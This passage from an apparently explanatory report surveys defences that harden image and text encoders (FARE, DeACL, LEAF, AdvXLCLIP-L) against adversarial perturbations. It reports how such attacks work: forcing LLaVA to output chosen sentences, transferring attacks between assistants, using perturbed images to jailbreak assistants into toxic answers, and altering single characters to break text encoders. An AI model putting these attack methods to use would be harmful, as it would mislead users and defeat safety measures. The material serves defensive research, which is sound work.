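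FARE did much better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 photos per sentence and 10,000 attack steps per photo. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded even at 2/255. With the encoder trained with FARE at 4/255, none succeeded at either 2/255 or 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%. The test also counted only exact matches as successes, so it would miss an answer that misled the user in other words.

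The swap also defeats attackers who still design their images against the old encoder. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP reduced LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5, although the two assistants have different language models. On the same images, LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder scored 108.8. This advantage lasts only until the attacker learns of the swap, because Schlarmann and colleagues published their hardened weights.

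The effect of hardening on clean-image accuracy varies widely. The stronger FARE encoder was slightly more accurate than CLIP on everyday objects in the CalTech dataset (84.7% versus 83.3%), but less accurate on car models (63.8% versus 77.9%), flowers (58.1% versus 79.2%), and satellite images (18.3% versus 62.6%). Users of a gardening platform would therefore notice the change, while people sharing holiday photos might hardly notice it.

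LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. On POPE, a test for this error, its score fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

### How much protection a component inherits

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out what a linear component gains from a robust encoder. A linear component gives category j the score W_j · h(x), where W_j is a list of weights. They prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the component's answer y if, for every such perturbation,

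‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (score_y − score_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The right-hand side is the winning category's lead, adjusted for how quickly that lead can shrink as the embedding moves. If the encoder's embedding can't move that far, the answer won't change.

We can estimate this safe distance for a zero-shot classifier, where each W_j is the embedding of a phrase. With the average ImageBind similarities given earlier, 0.29 to the right label and 0.09 to a random one, the lead is 0.20. If the two phrases have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, their vectors are 1 apart, so the safe distance is also 0.20. The targeted attack on ImageBind raised the similarity to the attacker's label from 0.09 to 0.96, so it moved a typical embedding by at least 1.07. Because the margin is so narrow, a hardened encoder would have to reduce that movement by a factor of more than five before the theorem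 guaranteed anything.

A second theorem bounds the average extra loss from an attack. Apart from a term for sampling error, this loss is at most the product of a constant, the size of the weights, and the average largest distance that a perturbation can move an embedding. Nern and colleagues call that average distance the adversarial sensitivity score.

The bound held in all their tests, but it was loose. One test used an encoder hardened on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos in 100 categories, and a classifier for the related CIFAR-10. The extra loss after scaling was 0.08, while the bound allowed up to 0.98. Many answers that the theorem couldn't guarantee also survived attack. A high sensitivity score is therefore a sign that the components may fail, but it doesn't prove they will.

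Sensitivity also depended heavily on the images. An encoder hardened on ImageNet had a sensitivity score of 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photos), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Computing the score requires no labels, so the platform's engineers could measure it on their own uploads before adopting a hardened encoder.

Engineers who build components can still remove some of the extra loss without changing the encoder. On CIFAR-10, adding a penalty on large weights reduced it from 0.74 to 0.46. But the theorems cover only linear components, such as a simple classifier or filter, and not image generators or assistants.

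### When the attacker aims at one task

Researchers had mostly tested hardened encoders on classification. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues added segmentation and depth estimation in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024). They hardened DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with DeACL. DeACL, which resembles FARE, keeps clean embeddings close to those of the original encoder and pulls perturbed embeddings towards clean ones. They then trained one linear layer for each task.

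The table shows scores before and after hardening, with a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible without using the component. The task attack uses the component as well.

| Task | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Classification, STL10 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.23 |
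| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

According to the abstract, such fine-tuning significantly degrades both clean and robust performance on tasks other than classification. The scores support this for clean performance, but robustness improved greatly against the embedding attack and barely changed against the task attacks, which were already almost completely successful.

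The theorem from Nern and colleagues helps explain how an embedding attack can fail where a task attack succeeds. An embedding attack moves the embedding as far as it can in whichever direction the encoder is least stable, and that direction may not matter to the component. A task attack moves the embedding directly towards the nearest wrong answer, which may be only a short distance away. Engineers who test a hardened encoder only with embedding attacks will therefore overestimate how safe their components are.

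The result is more encouraging about shared failure than it first looks, because hardening greatly weakened the attack that needs no knowledge of the components, and that attack is the main danger of sharing an encoder. An attacker who has a component's weights can still defeat that component. Anyone can get the weights of a zero-shot classifier or a text search built on public CLIP, because they are just embeddings of phrases, which the public text encoder computes.

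The only clear gain against a task attack was on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset Kowalczuk and colleagues used for hardening. This fits the sensitivity scores above, which were lowest on ordinary photos. Protection seems to weaken as the images become less like those used for hardening.

FARE did better than DeACL against attacks that use the whole system, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because Schlarmann and colleagues hardened a different encoder and attacked it with half the budget.

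### The price of staying close to CLIP

FARE works as a replacement because it imitates CLIP's embeddings. Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that this imitation also limits how robust the encoder can become. They compared FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size that another team trained from the start on perturbed images and captions from the web, without requiring it to match CLIP's embeddings.

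The table shows LLaVA's average scores on two captioning datasets and four sets of questions. The attack columns give its scores under the study's strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for larger images, so its scores differ from those in the original paper.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
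|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the assistant also trained on perturbed images | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44 | 30.19 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE under attack by about 28 points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also did better on clean images, so most of the usual trade-off between robustness and quality disappeared.

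Imitation could plausibly limit robustness. If CLIP's embeddings partly reflect faint textures that an attacker can alter, an encoder that has to reproduce them must stay sensitive to those textures. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because FARE was trained on only two passes through ImageNet, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L was trained from start to finish on perturbed images from a web-scale collection. The study doesn't include a version of FARE with that much training, which might close some of the gap.

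AdvXLCLIP-L has its own embedding space, so components built for CLIP can't use it without retraining. Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA in its usual two stages, first training the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, then training that layer and the language model together to follow instructions. The platform's engineers would have to do something similar for every component, and they couldn't do it for an assistant whose weights they don't have.

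As a compromise, engineers might use a linear map as an adapter between a robust encoder and their existing components. Malik and colleagues trained such maps from robust encoders' spaces into CLIP's to predict which encoders would work well in an assistant. The large encoders they mapped, which had been trained on perturbed images and captions from the web, kept much of their robustness in zero-shot classification, while those hardened only on ImageNet did poorly. The study used the maps only for diagnosis and tested them with a perturbation budget of just 1/255, so their value as adapters is unknown.

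The repair has to start with the encoder, because the rest of the assistant couldn't learn to correct the encoder's errors. Malik and colleagues also tried leaving ordinary CLIP in place and training the rest of the assistant on perturbed images. The captioning score on clean photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero.

They also found that further training can damage a robust encoder. In the last row of the table, the encoder stayed frozen while the assistant trained on perturbed images. When they let the encoder train too, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Developers such as the Qwen team start from a public encoder and keep training it. If they started from a hardened one, their training might undo part of the hardening.

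### Beyond the trained budget

Hardening weakens quickly, though not all at once, when an attacker exceeds the budget used in training. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 classified 43.1% of images correctly under attack at 2/255 and 20.5% at 4/255. The version trained at 4/255 blocked every targeted attack at that budget in the original tests, but Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against it. AdvXLCLIP-L, also hardened with a limited budget, still suppressed the 8/255 attacks.

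Malik and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, in which an altered image makes an assistant comply with harmful requests. They ran about 1,200 such requests with each image. At a perturbation size of 16/255, LLaVA gave 573 toxic answers with ordinary CLIP, 274 with FARE and 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L. At 128/255, a change anyone would notice, FARE did worse than unhardened CLIP, with 626 toxic answers compared to 541, while AdvXLCLIP-L had 271.

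Some attacks fall outside the budget. A sticker with the word "iPod" on an apple changes the pixels in a small area by far more than 8/255, and FARE doesn't train an encoder to resist that.

### Adding noise to the photo

The platform could also leave f as it is and add random noise to each photo before embedding it. This needs no training, and since the noise is added before f, it would affect every component. Malik and colleagues found that it raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images.

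The noise moves a perturbed photo's features back towards those of the clean original. The average similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as Malik and colleagues added more noise. In an assistant with a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 and barely changed.

The defence assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights but not how the platform processes photos before embedding them. On a photo-sharing platform, an attacker can upload test images and look at the resulting tags, so they may eventually work out the processing. Instructions warning the assistant that the image might be perturbed helped very little under the strongest attack.

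### Text needs its own protection

Hardening the image encoder does not protect the other encoders that share the space. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) applied FARE's objective to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give a sentence with one altered character nearly the same embedding as the original sentence.

Text can't be changed gradually the way pixel brightness can, so the attack used in training has to try out characters. LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. Attacking 128 sentences this way took about 3 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and training with it gave nearly the same robustness.

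Changing a single letter can also change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car", and an encoder that learned to ignore such changes would confuse real words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore exclude changes that produce another English word. Zero-shot image classification relies on the text encoder too, so without that rule, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for a model that used FARE alone.

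On AG-News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. In searches with two altered characters, LEAF found the right result about 10 percentage points more often than ordinary CLIP. Only models with both encoders hardened resisted attacks on both images and text.

On the platform, text hardening would protect search queries and instructions to an image generator. It matters less for the classifier and the filter, because the engineers write the phrases those use. The audio encoder would need a third round of hardening. FARE leaves clean embeddings mostly unchanged, so an audio encoder trained to match f should still roughly match h. If the engineers switched to an entirely new image encoder instead, they would have to retrain the audio encoder.

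### What it takes to replace an encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that replacing f with h changes the cosine similarity between a photo and any phrase by at most

2 · ‖h(x) − f(x)‖ / (length of the longer embedding).

If the embeddings have length 10 and the photo's embedding moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. That is small enough to leave many tags unchanged, but in ImageBind 0.1 would be half the average gap between the right label and a random one. The engineers would have to recheck the filter's thresholds, because a photo just below a threshold could end up above it.

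Old vectors in the search index would remain roughly comparable with new ones, so search could keep working during the change. The engineers should still recompute the old vectors, because hardening the encoder doesn't correct the false vectors of altered photos already in the index. At roughly 0.6 trillion operations per photo, a billion photos would take about 70 days on one processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, or about a week on ten. A large platform could afford this, but it would need to have kept the original files.

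Moving to an encoder with a new embedding space, such as AdvXLCLIP-L, requires much more work. Search can't mix old and new vectors, so the engineers would have to build a complete second index before switching over. They would also have to retrain the components.

A single repair also protects only the components that use f itself. Replacing the encoder behind search would not change an assistant such as Qwen3-VL, which runs its own copy. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to such an assistant after training, with little extra work, but that is a second repair that needs its own tests. A component that combines h's features with those of an ordinary encoder also gains little, because the combination is about as robust as the weaker encoder.

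### If everyone adopted it

There is little public evidence that companies use hardened encoders in their products. The tests above used LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which are assistants built for research, while documented systems such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL started from ordinary SigLIP encoders. A likely reason is the loss of quality. FARE's stronger version lowered LLaVA's score on ordinary questions by 6.2 points, and Schlarmann and colleagues observe that most users won't give up normal performance for robustness.

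AdvXLCLIP-L came much closer to CLIP on clean images, which weakens that objection. But developers now compare new encoders with SigLIP 2, which none of these studies hardened.

Wide adoption of a hardened encoder would make low-effort attacks harder everywhere, but thousands of firms would still depend on the same encoder. They would share its remaining weaknesses, such as FARE's poor accuracy on satellite images, and a perturbation slightly larger than the encoder was trained to resist could affect them all.

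Firms would also upgrade at different times. Perturbations made on FARE can damage an assistant that uses ordinary CLIP, so one altered image could work both on platforms that had replaced their encoder and on those that hadn't.
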